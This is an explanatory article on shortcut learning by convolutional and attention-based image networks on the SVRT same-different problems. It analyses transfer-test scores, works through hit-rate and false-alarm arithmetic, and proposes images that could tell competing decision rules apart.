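# Shortcut learning by vision networks on same-different tasks

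## What is a same-different task, and when is a correct answer a shortcut?

In a same-different task, a person or computer program looks at an image of two or more shapes and decides whether the shapes are identical, usually regardless of their positions. Researchers use these tasks to test whether an image network, a program that learns from examples to classify images, can learn relations between objects as well as the appearance of a single object. Several networks now score well, but a network can do so by using a rule other than the one the task's designers intended. Computer scientists call such a rule a shortcut.

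A simple same-different task uses small black-and-white images, each showing two irregular closed outlines with random shapes and positions. The second outline is an exact copy of the first in one class of images and a different shape in the other. The person or program taking the test has to work out this rule from examples. This is problem 1 of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) gave to both people and learning programs in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*.

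Psychologists also study sameness. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) separates perceptual concepts such as "cup", which group things by their looks, from relational concepts such as "same", which apply only to two or more things at once. Pigeons, dolphins, dogs, ducklings and bees, among other animals, have learned to tell same from different. By 2020, image networks had overtaken a human tester at classifying photographs, but Stabinger and colleagues argued that relations remained much harder for the networks.

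### The SVRT and its human results

Every SVRT image is 128 × 128 pixels, each black or white. Each problem has two classes, and a small program for each class can generate any number of images. Some of the problems are spatial-relation tasks, in which the arrangement of the shapes decides the class. In problem 4, for example, a small shape is either inside or outside a large one, and in problem 9 the largest of three shapes is either between the other two or at one end. Fleuret and colleagues left out texture, shading and familiar objects so that only the relation would matter. Memorising the shapes doesn't help, because they are new in each image.

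Twenty members of the Johns Hopkins University community, aged 18 to 21, attempted all 23 problems. They saw one image at a time, assigned it to a class and learned at once whether they were right. Earlier images stayed on the screen, sorted into their correct classes. Participants solved a problem if they gave seven correct answers in a row within 35 images. They succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, and in those they saw about six images on average before they grasped the rule. Boosting, a standard learning method of the time that adds up the votes of many simple image measurements, got its error rate below 10% on only 11 problems, even with 10,000 training examples for each.

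The people in this comparison learned while they answered, whereas the programs were trained before being tested. Lu, Lowe and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations in Synthetic Visual Reasoning* that someone guessing would get seven correct answers in a row within 35 images about 11% of the time, so about two of 20 guessers would pass. This barely affects the result for problem 1, which 19 of the 20 participants solved.

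### What the two classes contain

Whether a shortcut works depends on what the program draws in both classes, but descriptions of the SVRT often give only one. In their appendix, Fleuret and colleagues describe both classes for problems 5 and 7, but only the class with matching shapes for problems 1, 15, 21 and 22. Lu and colleagues, who drew their images with a copy of the original program, report that the shapes in the other class of these four problems are simply different. The table also shows how the 20 participants did, with the average taken over those who succeeded.

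| Problem | Every image has | Matching class | Non-matching class | Participants who failed | Average images before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two shapes | identical apart from position | different | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | four shapes | two pairs of identical shapes | all four different | 4 | 5.9 |
| 7 | six shapes | three groups of two identical shapes | two groups of three identical shapes | 4 | 6.4 |
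| 15 | four shapes of equal size at the corners of a square | all four identical | all four different | 2 | 3.2 |
| 21 | two shapes | one is a moved, resized and rotated copy of the other | different | 7 | 13.1 |
| 22 | three shapes in a row | all three identical | all three different | 0 | 4.4 |

The names "matching" and "non-matching" are less likely to cause confusion than category numbers. *GAMR* (Vaishnav and Serre, 2022) puts the four identical shapes of problem 15 in category 1 in one passage and in category 2 in another. The names don't fit problem 7 well, because every shape there has a match in both classes, so "groups of two" and "groups of three" are clearer.

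Researchers also sort the problems differently. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) counts a problem as same-different if the description by Fleuret and colleagues contains words like "same" or "identical". *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning* (Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues, 2021) instead groups the problems by how readily networks learned them, which put problem 15 among the spatial-relation tasks. *Mind the GAP* (2024) uses a list that still places it there. Yet the answer to problem 15 depends on whether four shapes are identical, so it is a same-different task however a network solves it.

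Vaishnav and Serre describe problems 5, 7 and 22 as tasks that involve counting, referring to images in the matching class. To confirm that an image belongs to that class, one has to find three identical shapes in problem 22 and two pairs in problem 5. Problem 7 requires telling groups of two from groups of three.

But choosing between two classes requires only enough evidence to rule one of them out. In problems 5 and 22, the non-matching images contain no identical shapes, so finding a single match is enough to classify an image without counting. Problem 7 requires more, because both classes contain matches. Even so, it is enough to pick any one of the six shapes and look for its copies. If there is one other copy, the shapes come in groups of two, and if there are two, they come in groups of three.

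### How a convolutional network learns such a task

An image network is a long calculation that turns pixel values into a verdict about the class. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Stabinger and colleagues explain that the neurons form layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer takes its inputs from one small patch of the image. The network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position, so a filter that responds to a sharp corner at the top left also responds to the same corner at the bottom right. The nine networks in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* had first-layer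 filters of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 pixels. Later layers combine these responses over increasingly large areas, and the last layers draw on the whole image.

ResNet-50 (short for "residual network") is a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. The version that Vaishnav and Serre trained has 23 million adjustable numbers. Extra connections carry the input of each small block of layers past the block and add it to the block's output, so the block only needs to supply a correction. This makes such a deep network practical to train. ResNet-50 has no separate part for finding objects or for storing one shape while it processes another.

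During training, a loss function measures the gap between the network's output for an image and the correct class as a single number. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce this number slightly, and repeats the step over thousands of images. This procedure has no built-in concept of sameness, pairs or counting. The class labels are the only link between the network and the rule, so two rules that produce the same labels for the training images do equally well on the loss.

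Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of new images from the same drawing program. Vaishnav and colleagues trained networks of 18, 50 and 152 layers on each SVRT problem separately, with between 500 and 120,000 training images, and tested them on 40,000 others. When the two classes are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, the chance level. On 40,000 images, guessing would seldom score more than half a percentage point above or below that. A network that scores 55% is therefore doing better than guessing, but its score alone is not enough to tell what in the images it is responding to.

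ResNet-50 does far better than that on most of the SVRT. Vaishnav and colleagues found that 500 examples were enough for it to perform well on seven of the problems, most of them spatial-relation tasks, while problem 21 took 120,000. Lu and colleagues report that Borowski and co-workers trained a ResNet-50 to above 90% on all 23 problems in 2019, but add that decent performance does not necessarily mean a machine has learned a human-like concept.

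An ordinary test set has all the peculiarities of the training images because the same program drew both. An out-of-distribution test removes some of them by changing how the images look while keeping the same rule. *Mind the GAP* describes one such test for problem 1, with the original training images and 13 added test sets, each using a different kind of unfamiliar shape.

### Shortcuts, irrelevant cues and partial cues

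*Recurrent Vision Transformer for Solving Visual Reasoning Problems* (2021), which covers four SVRT problems including 1, 5 and 21, states that "the only way to succeed is to discover the underlying rule". Fleuret and colleagues had made a weaker claim. They designed the test so that someone who understands the rule can separate the two classes perfectly, but separating them does not prove that someone has understood the rule, because a different rule may also work.

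Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut" in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020), which Vaishnav and colleagues cite. A shortcut is a decision rule that gives correct answers on the test images but differs from the intended rule, which the designers used to divide the images into classes. It fails on images where the two rules disagree. The term applies to the rule behind an answer. A network that correctly labels an image "matching" may have compared the outlines or relied on something else entirely.

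A network can also answer correctly by using an irrelevant cue. Suppose the program for problem 1 drew matching shapes slightly larger than non-matching ones. The amount of black in the image would then predict the class, and a network could score well by adding up dark pixels without comparing the shapes. Size is not part of the rule and correlates with the label only because of how someone wrote the program. Fleuret and colleagues guarded against this by equalising the average number of black pixels in the two classes, but still found other statistical differences between them.

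A partial cue, by contrast, is only part of the intended rule. The rule of problem 5 requires two matching pairs, but a network might answer "matching" as soon as it finds one. Vaishnav and Serre believe ResNet-50 follows this one-pair rule. Such a network does compare shapes, but it does not establish how many matching pairs there are.

The two shortcuts require different tests. If researchers remove the size difference from the imagined problem 1, a network that adds up dark pixels falls to chance level, which shows that it learned nothing about sameness. The same change would not affect a network that uses the one-pair rule. To detect that rule, researchers need images with exactly one matching pair, and even if the network fails on them, they should still credit it with the ability to detect a match.

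It is sometimes unclear whether a cue counts as a shortcut. Vaishnav and colleagues speculated that networks solve problem 15 from the layout, by telling a square (four identical shapes) from a trapezoid (four different ones). That would be an irrelevant cue, but the appendix by Fleuret and colleagues places the four shapes at the corners of a square in both classes, so the shortcut cannot work quite as described. A network might instead detect that four copies of one outline at the corners of a square form a pattern that repeats at a regular interval, unlike four different outlines. This regularity is a real consequence of sameness, but it would be of little help if the copies were scattered about the image.

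### Two rules with the same score

We can write the images in Problem 5 as strings of letters, where each letter stands for an outline. AABB is an image with two matching pairs, and ABCD is an image with four different shapes.

| Image | Intended rule: two matching pairs | One-pair rule | Does problem 5 include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | matching | matching | yes |
| ABCD | non-matching | non-matching | yes |
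| AABC | non-matching | matching | no |

The program for problem 5 draws only AABB and ABCD images, and the two rules give the same answers on both. Both rules score 100% on a test set of any size. In general, the accuracies of two rules can differ by at most the share of test images on which their answers differ, which here is zero. Even a few AABC images might not reveal the one-pair rule. If they made up 2% of the test set and the designers counted them as non-matching, the one-pair rule would score 98%, and most readers would attribute the missing two points to ordinary error.

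The same reasoning applies to people. Sixteen of the 20 participants passed problem 5 by giving seven correct answers in a row, but a participant who noticed only that some of the shapes matched would also have passed. The 2011 results therefore do not show that people learned to look for two pairs.

The one-pair rule is not a mistake on problem 5 as far as the score goes, since Fleuret and colleagues never assigned an image like AABC to either class. It becomes a mistake when someone concludes from the score that the network finds two pairs, or uses the network on images where one pair does not determine the answer. In problem 7, for example, every image contains a matching pair, so a network that used the one-pair rule would give the same answer each time and score exactly 50%.

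## How can finding one matching pair give a score above chance?

A test on problem 5 can't distinguish the one-pair rule from the intended rule, since both label every image correctly. The two rules may give different labels on another problem, where the images contain a different number of shapes or matches. Researchers can therefore train a network on one problem and test it on a second without further training, which they call zero-shot transfer. Vaishnav and Serre reported nine such tests, and they believe, based on the scores, that ResNet-50 looks for a single matching pair.

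### The transfer experiment

They trained networks separately on problems 1, 5, 7, 21 and 23, with 10,000 images for each, and then tested each network on one to three other problems. Each test problem shared at least one elementary relation with the training problem, and that relation had to belong to the same category in both. For example, category 1 contains two identical shapes in problem 1 and three identical shapes in problem 22. The categories had to match because a network that has learned to answer "category 1" for identical shapes would still give that answer if the labels were swapped.

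The experiment compared a plain ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with self-attention, and GAMR, the researchers' own design. Self-attention is an added layer that relates every part of the image to every other part. GAMR picks out a few parts of the image in turn and stores them in a memory before comparing them. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on problem | Tested on problem | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with self-attention | GAMR |
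|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 73.04 | 53.03 | 72.07 |
| 1 | 15 | 78.87 | 92.07 | 92.53 |
| 1 | 22 | 67.15 | 80.10 | 84.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 92.28 | 85.73 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 15 | 49.95 | 62.69 | 84.36 |
| 5 | 22 | 50.19 | 55.69 | 76.47 |
| 7 | 22 | 50.37 | 79.11 | 83.80 |
| 21 | 15 | 49.76 | 50.00 | 90.53 |
| 23 | 8 | 59.25 | 58.90 | 85.84 |

The last row tests whether one shape is inside another, so the one-pair rule doesn't apply to it. ResNet-50 performs at chance in four of the other eight rows and well above chance in the remaining four. Vaishnav and Serre nevertheless describe its performance in the main text as "chance level" and attribute it to shortcut learning and rote memorization.

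Their supplement is more specific. They believe that ResNet-50, after training on problem 1, beats chance on problems 5, 15 and 22 because it decides "as soon as it finds that identical pair". After training on problem 5, they write, it again looks for one pair, which helps on problem 1 but not on 15 and 22. They suggest that it might do the same after training on problem 7.

"As soon as" must mean that if an image contains one match, further matches don't change the answer. The phrase can't be literal, because ResNet-50 runs the same calculation on every image and can't stop early.

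### What a one-pair rule predicts

To compare the rule with the scores, we need two rates. Let *h*, the hit rate, be the share of matching images that a network labels "matching". Let *f*, the false-alarm rate, be the share of non-matching images to which it gives the same label. When the two classes are equally common,

accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2

so *h* − *f* is twice the accuracy minus 1. ResNet-50's 73.04% on problem 5 means that *h* − *f* = 0.46. Very different networks could produce this figure. One might recognise every image with two matching pairs and also label 54% of the images with four different shapes "matching" (*h* = 1, *f* = 0.54). Another might never raise a false alarm but miss more than half of the matching images (*h* = 0.46, *f* = 0). Only the first looks much like a network that has found one pair and is satisfied. Vaishnav and Serre's table gives accuracy alone,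 so the scores don't tell us which kind of error ResNet-50 made.

A perfect one-pair detector scores 100% when only the matching class contains a matching pair. It scores 50% when both classes contain one (*h* = *f* = 1) or neither does (*h* = *f* = 0).

Going by the class descriptions of Fleuret and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, this detector would solve exactly four of the 23 SVRT problems: 1, 5, 15 and 22. It would score 50% on problems 6, 7, 10, 13, 14, 16, 17 and 18, where every image contains a match. It would also score 50% on problems 2, 3, 4, 9, 11, 12 and 23, where identical shapes play no part. Problems 8, 19, 20 and 21 depend on resized, mirrored or rotated copies. A detector that accepts only exact copies would be at chance on these too, while one that tolerates the right changes could solve problems 19, 20 and 21. (Problem 8 also requires the small shape to be inside the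 large one.)

The three problems on which Vaishnav and Serre tested the networks trained on problem 1 are therefore the only others that a one-pair detector can solve outright. Testing on them is a poor way to detect the shortcut, because a network that counted the matches correctly would also score 100%. Neither detecting one pair nor counting the matches would by itself produce a score of 73%.

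The word "shortcut" is also problematic here. Images in problem 1 contain only two shapes, so finding one matching pair is the intended rule. The training images don't show how the rule should apply to four shapes. A network might extend it to "at least two shapes match" or to "all the shapes match", and both are consistent with problem 1.

### How mistakes about single pairs add up

A one-pair rule can still produce a middling score if the network sometimes sees a match that isn't there. Two shapes make one pair, but four shapes A, B, C and D make six: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A false match in any of the six is enough to get a non-matching image wrong. If the network mistakes a pair of different shapes for a match with probability *q*, and its mistakes on different pairs are independent, the false-alarm rate for four different shapes is

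*f* = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶

Three shapes form three pairs, so the exponent is 3. The next table gives the resulting accuracy for a network that never misses a real match.

| False-match rate per pair | Two shapes (problem 1) | Three shapes (problem 22) | Four shapes (problems 5 and 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 92.9% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 76.6% |
| 12% | 94.0% | 84.1% | 73.2% |

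With a false-match rate of 12%, a network could score 94% on problem 1 but only 73% on problem 5, which is close to ResNet-50's score. The one-pair explanation can therefore account for that score. But the same rate predicts 73% on problem 15 and 84% on problem 22, where ResNet-50 scored 79% and 67%. Problem 22 offers the fewest opportunities for a false match, so it should have been the easiest of the three, but it was the hardest.

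Perhaps the network also misses real matches. Let *p* be the probability that it recognises a matching pair. The matching images contain two matching pairs in problem 5, three in problem 22 and six in problem 15 (all four shapes are identical, so every pair matches). The differences between hit rate and false-alarm rate are then:

- Problem 5: *h* − *f* = (1 − *q*)⁶ − (1 − *p*)²(1 − *q*)⁴
- Problem 22: *h* − *f* = (1 − *q*)³ − (1 − *p*)³
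- Problem 15: *h* − *f* = (1 − *q*)⁶ − (1 − *p*)⁶

As long as the network is more likely to detect a match where there is one than where there isn't (*p* greater than *q*), the value for problem 22 is never below the value for problem 5, so no such rates can reproduce ResNet-50's lower score on problem 22. Real mistakes won't be fully independent, since AB and AC share a shape, and an odd outline may cause errors in every pair that includes it. That would change the numbers, but it is hard to see why it would make three shapes harder than four. More likely, the network compares shapes less well in some layouts than in others, in which case its scores depend on more than the one-pair rule.

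The one-pair rule can match GAMR's transfer score on problem 15, but that match alone could mislead, because the same approach overestimates GAMR's scores on problems 5 and 22. After training on 10,000 images of problem 1, GAMR scored 97.34% on new images of the same problem. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, *q* and 1 − *p* are both 2.66%. The formula for problem 15 then gives 92.5%, and GAMR scored 92.53%. The predictions are 92.5% for problem 5, where GAMR scored 72.07%, and 96.1% for problem 22, where it scored 84.91%.

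Even if all of GAMR's mistakes on problem 1 were false matches, *q* would rise to about 5.3% and the predicted accuracy on problem 5 would still be 86%. Something else goes wrong in both GAMR and ResNet-50 when the number of shapes rises from two to four.

### Which rules fit the scores?

The best evidence that ResNet-50 doesn't look for two pairs is its score when trained on problem 5 and tested on problem 1. A network that had learned to require two matching pairs would find only one in the matching images of problem 1, so it would label them "non-matching" and score 50%. ResNet-50 scored 92.28%, which gives *h* − *f* = 0.85, so it labelled at least 85% of the matching images "matching". One matching pair was therefore enough when the image contained only two shapes.

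ResNet-50's failure on problems 15 and 22 after training on problem 5 suggests that it did not learn to label an image "matching" whenever it finds one matching pair. A network using that rule would do well on both problems, just as on problem 1. Vaishnav and Serre use the rule to explain this failure, but they also use it to explain why ResNet-50 beats chance on the same two problems after training on problem 1. The rule can't explain both results without some further difference between the two trained networks.

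The table compares the networks' scores with the predictions of several rules. The first four rows show what a network would score if it applied each rule without error, and the remaining rows show the networks' actual scores, rounded to whole per cent.

| Rule or network | Problem 1 | Problem 5 | Problem 15 | Problem 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one matching pair | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
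| At least two matching pairs | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every shape has exactly one copy | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All shapes identical | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, trained on 1 | – | 73 | 79 | 67 |
| ResNet-50, trained on 5 | 92 | – | 50 | 50 |
| With self-attention, trained on 1 | – | 53 | 92 | 80 |
| With self-attention, trained on 5 | 86 | – | 63 | 56 |
| GAMR, trained on 1 | – | 72 | 93 | 85 |
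| GAMR, trained on 5 | 93 | – | 84 | 76 |

The ResNet-50 trained on problem 5 comes closest to the rule "every shape has exactly one copy". Two identical shapes satisfy this rule, as do two pairs, but three or four identical shapes don't. This rule is arguably closer to the intended rule of problem 5 than the one-pair rule is. I wouldn't conclude that ResNet-50 learned it, because three scores are too few and a score of 50% has more ordinary explanations. But a network can fail to transfer because it learned the first problem too exactly for its rule to carry over, so a failure to transfer is not in itself a sign of a shortcut.

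When trained on problem 1, the ResNet-50 with self-attention fits the rule "all shapes identical" fairly well. It is near chance on problem 5, where no image has four identical shapes, and does well on the other two. GAMR's scores look most like those of an imperfect one-pair rule, because they are well above chance on every problem that such a rule can solve. Vaishnav and Serre report that GAMR took this shortcut on problem 5, based on attribution maps in which its answer depended on only one of the two pairs. They published maps only for GAMR, so the claim about ResNet-50 remains an inference from its scores.

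The two networks also did about equally well in the test that first suggests the shortcut. When trained on problem 1 and tested on problem 5, ResNet-50 scored 73.04% and GAMR 72.07%. The one-point difference means little, because the table gives one score for each combination and no spread over repeated training runs. If ResNet-50's score comes from looking for one matching pair, GAMR's probably does too.

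### What else could produce the same scores

A network may score 50% even if it can compare shapes correctly. Its last layer produces a number for each image, and the network labels the image "matching" if this number is above a threshold that suited the training images. When the layout or the number of shapes changes, all the numbers may rise or fall together. If every image in problem 15 ended up above the threshold, the network would label them all "matching" and score 50%, even if four identical shapes always produced a higher number than four different ones.

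This is a real possibility for the ResNet-50 trained on problem 5. It scored 49.95% on problem 15, which is within 20 images of exactly half of a 40,000-image test set, though random guessing could also produce that score. GAMR may be less prone to such shifts because it rescales the features of each image separately. When Vaishnav and Serre removed this step, GAMR generalized much worse.

Researchers can report *h* and *f* separately, which would show whether the network gave nearly the same answer every time. They can also report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen matching image a higher number than a randomly chosen non-matching one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. If ResNet-50 had an area of 0.9 on problem 15, the comparison would have transferred and only the threshold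 would be wrong.

A network might also score above chance by responding to repetition in the image as a whole, without comparing any two shapes. Two copies of the same outline produce evenly spaced stripes in the image's Fourier spectrum, a description of the image as a sum of waves. The boosting program of Fleuret and colleagues could not isolate a shape, but it could use measurements of the Fourier spectrum. With 10,000 training images per problem, its error rate was 0.4% on problem 15, 1.6% on problem 1, 3.1% on problem 22 and 13.3% on problem 5.

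After training on problem 1, both GAMR and the ResNet-50 with self-attention were most accurate on transfer problem 15, then 22, then 5. This order fits a response to overall repetition, but it also fits a pair detector that misses some matches, because the matching images in these problems contain six, three and two matching pairs respectively. Accuracy on these problems therefore can't separate the two explanations.

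### Did ResNet-50 learn problems 7 and 21 at all?

Transfer scores can show what a network learned only if it learned something. We can be confident that the ResNet-50 trained on problem 5 did, because it scored 92.28% on problem 1. We can't be confident of this for problems 7 and 21, from which ResNet-50 transferred at chance level. Vaishnav and colleagues placed these two problems in a group that none of their ResNet-50s without attention fully learned, even with 15,000 training images, and the transfer experiment used 10,000. A network that is barely above chance on its own training problem will be at chance on others too, whatever rule it would have learned with more images.

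The one-pair explanation is particularly hard to apply to problem 7. Vaishnav and Serre suggest that ResNet-50, after training on this problem, might still be looking for only one pair. But a network that did only this would have scored 50% on problem 7, so it would not have learned the problem.

Even a network that had learned the intended rule of problem 7 perfectly would score at most 50% on problem 22. In the numbering of Fleuret and colleagues, groups of two are category 1 of problem 7 and groups of three are category 2, but three identical shapes are category 1 of problem 22. The network would treat the three identical shapes as a group of three and wrongly answer "category 2". Three different shapes form no groups, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

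GAMR scored 83.80%, so it put at least 68% of the images with three identical shapes in the category that had contained groups of two in training. Vaishnav and Serre credit this to GAMR having learned to compare and count shapes, which would make sense if their category numbers for one of the two problems were the reverse of the original ones. Otherwise, GAMR may have counted matching pairs instead of the shapes in a group. Three identical shapes contain three matching pairs, as do three groups of two, while two groups of three contain six. In either case, ResNet-50's 50.37% in this row is poor evidence of a shortcut.

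The comparison between the networks is uneven for problem 21. GAMR clearly learned something from that problem, since after training on it GAMR scored 86.95% on problem 19, which involves only resizing, and 90.86% on problem 1. Vaishnav and Serre give no such scores for ResNet-50. The version with self-attention scored 50.00% on problem 15, the score a network gets by giving the same answer to every image. Random guessing on 40,000 images would come that close to 50% only about once in 50 tries. Reporting accuracy on the training problem beside each transfer score would show whether a network failed to transfer what it learned or failed to learn the training problem.

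### Images that would decide the matter

The most direct test is to show a network trained on problem 5 a few thousand AABC images (one matching pair and two unmatched shapes), without retraining it, and record how often it answers "matching". The one-pair rule and the intended rule of problem 5 give different answers on these images.

Researchers would have to compare the share of AABC images labelled "matching" with the shares for ordinary AABB and ABCD images, because false matches affect all three. Suppose a network recognises 97% of matching pairs and mistakes 3% of different pairs for matches. If it required only one matching pair, it would label about 97% of AABC images "matching", along with 17% of ABCD images. If it required two, the share for AABC would be about 14%. Even a rough estimate would be enough to tell these two rules apart. A share around the middle would suggest that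 the network adds up evidence of matching without applying a strict rule.

AABC images would not tell the rule "every shape has exactly one copy" from the other rules that require more than one pair. Images with three or four identical shapes would help with that, and the SVRT programs already draw several kinds:

| Image | Where to get it | At least one pair | At least two pairs | Every shape has exactly one copy | All shapes identical |
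|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | altered program for problem 5 | matching | non-matching | non-matching | non-matching |
| AAAB | problem 17 | matching | matching | non-matching | non-matching |
| AAA | problem 14 | matching | matching | non-matching | matching |
| AAAA, not in a square | problem 10, category 2 | matching | matching | non-matching | matching |

The last row would also help explain why the ResNet-50 trained on problem 5 was at chance on problem 15. If the network labels four identical shapes "matching" only when they don't form a square, the layout caused the failure. If it labels them "non-matching" in both cases, it is probably using a rule that excludes groups of four. The test would also need images of four different shapes in the same layouts as a control, in case the network gives every image the same answer.

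For networks trained on problem 1, however, both "some two shapes match" and "all the shapes match" are reasonable extensions of what they learned. Testing them on AABC would show which rule each network uses, but neither answer would be an error. The same is true of a network trained on problem 22 and shown AAB, a row with one matching pair and one odd shape. If it answers "matching", it has learned that one match is enough, which was sufficient for problem 22.

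Vaishnav and Serre did not run the AABC test. Their transfer images came from the existing SVRT problems, and Fleuret and colleagues don't describe any of those as having exactly one matching pair and two unmatched shapes. Vaishnav and colleagues didn't run it either, because they tested each network on the problem it was trained on.

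## How do scores on single tasks and altered images expose unintended cues?

A network can pass a same-different task without comparing shapes if the two classes also differ in some simpler way. Fleuret and colleagues found such a difference in their own SVRT images. Every image in problem 8 contains a large shape and a small one. In category 1, the small shape is a scaled-down copy of the large one and lies inside it. In category 2, the small shape either lies outside the large one or has a different outline. The rule requires checking both position and shape, but Fleuret and colleagues could sort the images with an error rate of only 9% by applying a threshold to how widely the black pixels were spread.

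Their measure was the variance of the pixel positions, which is the average squared distance of the black pixels from their common centre. For an image with two outlines, it is

*V* = *wV*₁ + (1 − *w*)*V*₂ + *w*(1 − *w*)*d*²

where *w* is the first outline's share of the black pixels, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the two outlines around their own centres, and *d* is the distance between those centres. Suppose the outlines are circles with radii of 30 and 15 pixels. The larger one has two thirds of the black pixels, and the first two terms add up to 675. If the small circle is inside the large one, *d* is at most 15 and *V* at most 725. If it is outside, *d* is at least 45 and *V* at least 1,125. A threshold of 900 would separate these images perfectly. The SVRT shapes are irregular and vary in size, so the separation there is less clean.

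The threshold ignores whether the outlines match, so it fails on category 2 images in which a small, different shape lies inside the large one. Such images must be fairly rare, because if they made up half of category 2, the threshold would get about a quarter of all images wrong. Whether one shape lies inside the other is thus a partial cue that is almost enough by itself. Boosting, with its full set of measurements and 10,000 training examples, had an error rate of 9.9% on this problem, no better than the single threshold.

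Fleuret and colleagues noticed the cue when they looked at which measurements boosting had selected. They report that the same cue works on several other problems, and that similar differences in the spread of the pixels reveal symmetry.

### Scores problem by problem

An average over many problems can hide such cues. In *25 years of CNNs*, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) compared the convolutional networks LeNet, from 1989, and GoogLeNet, from 2014. They trained each network separately on 20 of the 23 SVRT problems, with 40,000 images per problem, and tested it on 20,000 new ones. GoogLeNet averaged 76%, no better than LeNet's 77%.

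LeNet averaged 95% and GoogLeNet almost 100% on the eight problems that depend only on the position, size or grouping of the shapes. On most of the 12 problems that involve comparing shapes, both scored close to 50%. General difficulty doesn't fully explain this gap, because it was much smaller for Boosting, which averaged 81% on the comparison problems and 86% on the others, and for people, whose estimated averages were 90% and 97%.

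The table gives accuracies in per cent for the comparison problems and for problem 10, in which four identical shapes either form a square or don't. The last two columns are from the 2011 tests of boosting with 10,000 examples. One version used only counts of black pixels in rectangular parts of the image, and the other also used measurements of edges and of the Fourier spectrum.

| Problem | LeNet | GoogLeNet | Boosting, pixel counts only | Boosting, all measurements |
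|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 50 | 57 | 98 |
| 5 | 54 | 50 | 57 | 87 |
| 6 | 76 | 86 | 78 | 76 |
| 7 | 53 | 50 | 53 | 76 |
| 8 | 94 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | 52 | 50 | 69 | 100 |
| 16 | 98 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| 17 | 75 | 95 | 71 | 67 |
| 19 | 51 | 50 | 51 | 61 |
| 20 | 55 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| 21 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 22 | 59 | 50 | 64 | 97 |
| 10 (spatial) | 99 | 100 | 87 | 94 |

Both networks do well on problems 6, 8 and 17, but they probably didn't learn to compare shapes there, because neither can do the simpler task of telling whether the two shapes in problem 1 are identical. The boosting scores also suggest that success on these three problems doesn't require comparing shapes. Edge and Fourier measurements raise boosting's accuracy on problem 1 from 57% to 98% but don't help at all on the other three, so boosting could learn what it learned about them from roughly where the black pixels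 are.

Some of LeNet's lower scores are also too high to be luck, although Stabinger and colleagues describe them as not significantly above chance. Someone guessing on 20,000 images would rarely score more than 0.7 percentage points from 50%, but LeNet scored 57% on problem 1 and 59% on problem 22. On ten of the 12 comparison problems, its score is within about five points of what boosting achieved from pixel counts alone. LeNet may have used the same slight differences in where the ink lies, but similar scores don't prove that two programs use the same cue.

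### Making all the shapes identical

Stabinger and colleagues suspected that the networks solved problems 6, 8 and 17 without comparing shapes. To check, they drew new images in which all the shapes were identical, in both classes, and then trained and tested the networks again on these images. Comparing shapes could no longer distinguish the classes, so if the original scores had depended on comparison, the new ones should have fallen to chance.

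Altering the images barely changed the scores. LeNet went from 76% to 75% on problem 6 and from 94% to 95% on problem 8, and Stabinger and colleagues report that the altered problems generally gave results similar to the originals. The networks didn't need to compare shapes to reach their original scores.

Stabinger and colleagues concluded that the networks were exploiting an unintended pattern left by the program that drew the images. They reasoned that the altered problems should be impossible to solve in theory. Going by the class descriptions of Fleuret and colleagues, however, the positions of the shapes are enough to solve them, or nearly so:

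- **Problem 6:** Each image has two pairs of identical shapes. In category 1, the distance between the two members is the same for both pairs. If all four shapes are identical, one can no longer tell which belong together, but there are only three ways to divide four shapes into pairs. One can check whether any of the three gives equal distances.
- **Problem 8:** The small shape is still inside the large one in category 1 and usually outside it in category 2.
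- **Problem 17:** Three of the four shapes are identical, and in category 1 they are all equally far from the odd one out. Without knowing which shape is the odd one, one can still check whether any of the four is equally far from the other three.

This would also explain why GoogLeNet did better on problem 17 than on problem 6. In problem 6, two distances may be nearly equal by accident, and there are three chances for this to happen. In problem 17, three distances would all have to be nearly equal, so a misleading image is less likely.

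The networks therefore probably rely on only part of the intended rule. Position is half of that rule in all three problems, and the other half adds little to the score. This weakness comes more from the design of the problems than from a stray trace of the drawing program, so fixing it means changing the design. To test comparison in problem 17, designers could place one shape at an equal distance from the other three in both classes and make it the odd one out in only one class.

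### Does image size explain problem 16?

LeNet scored 98% on problem 16 and GoogLeNet 50%, although GoogLeNet is the newer and larger network. Each image in this problem has six shapes, three on each side of a vertical midline. In category 1, the shapes on one side are mirror images of those on the other, and in category 2 they are shifted copies.

Stabinger and colleagues drew the images at 64 × 64 pixels for LeNet and at 224 × 224 for GoogLeNet. They suspected that drawing shapes this small had left a pattern that only LeNet could use. When they retrained LeNet on 128 × 128 images, its accuracy dropped to 50%, as they had expected.

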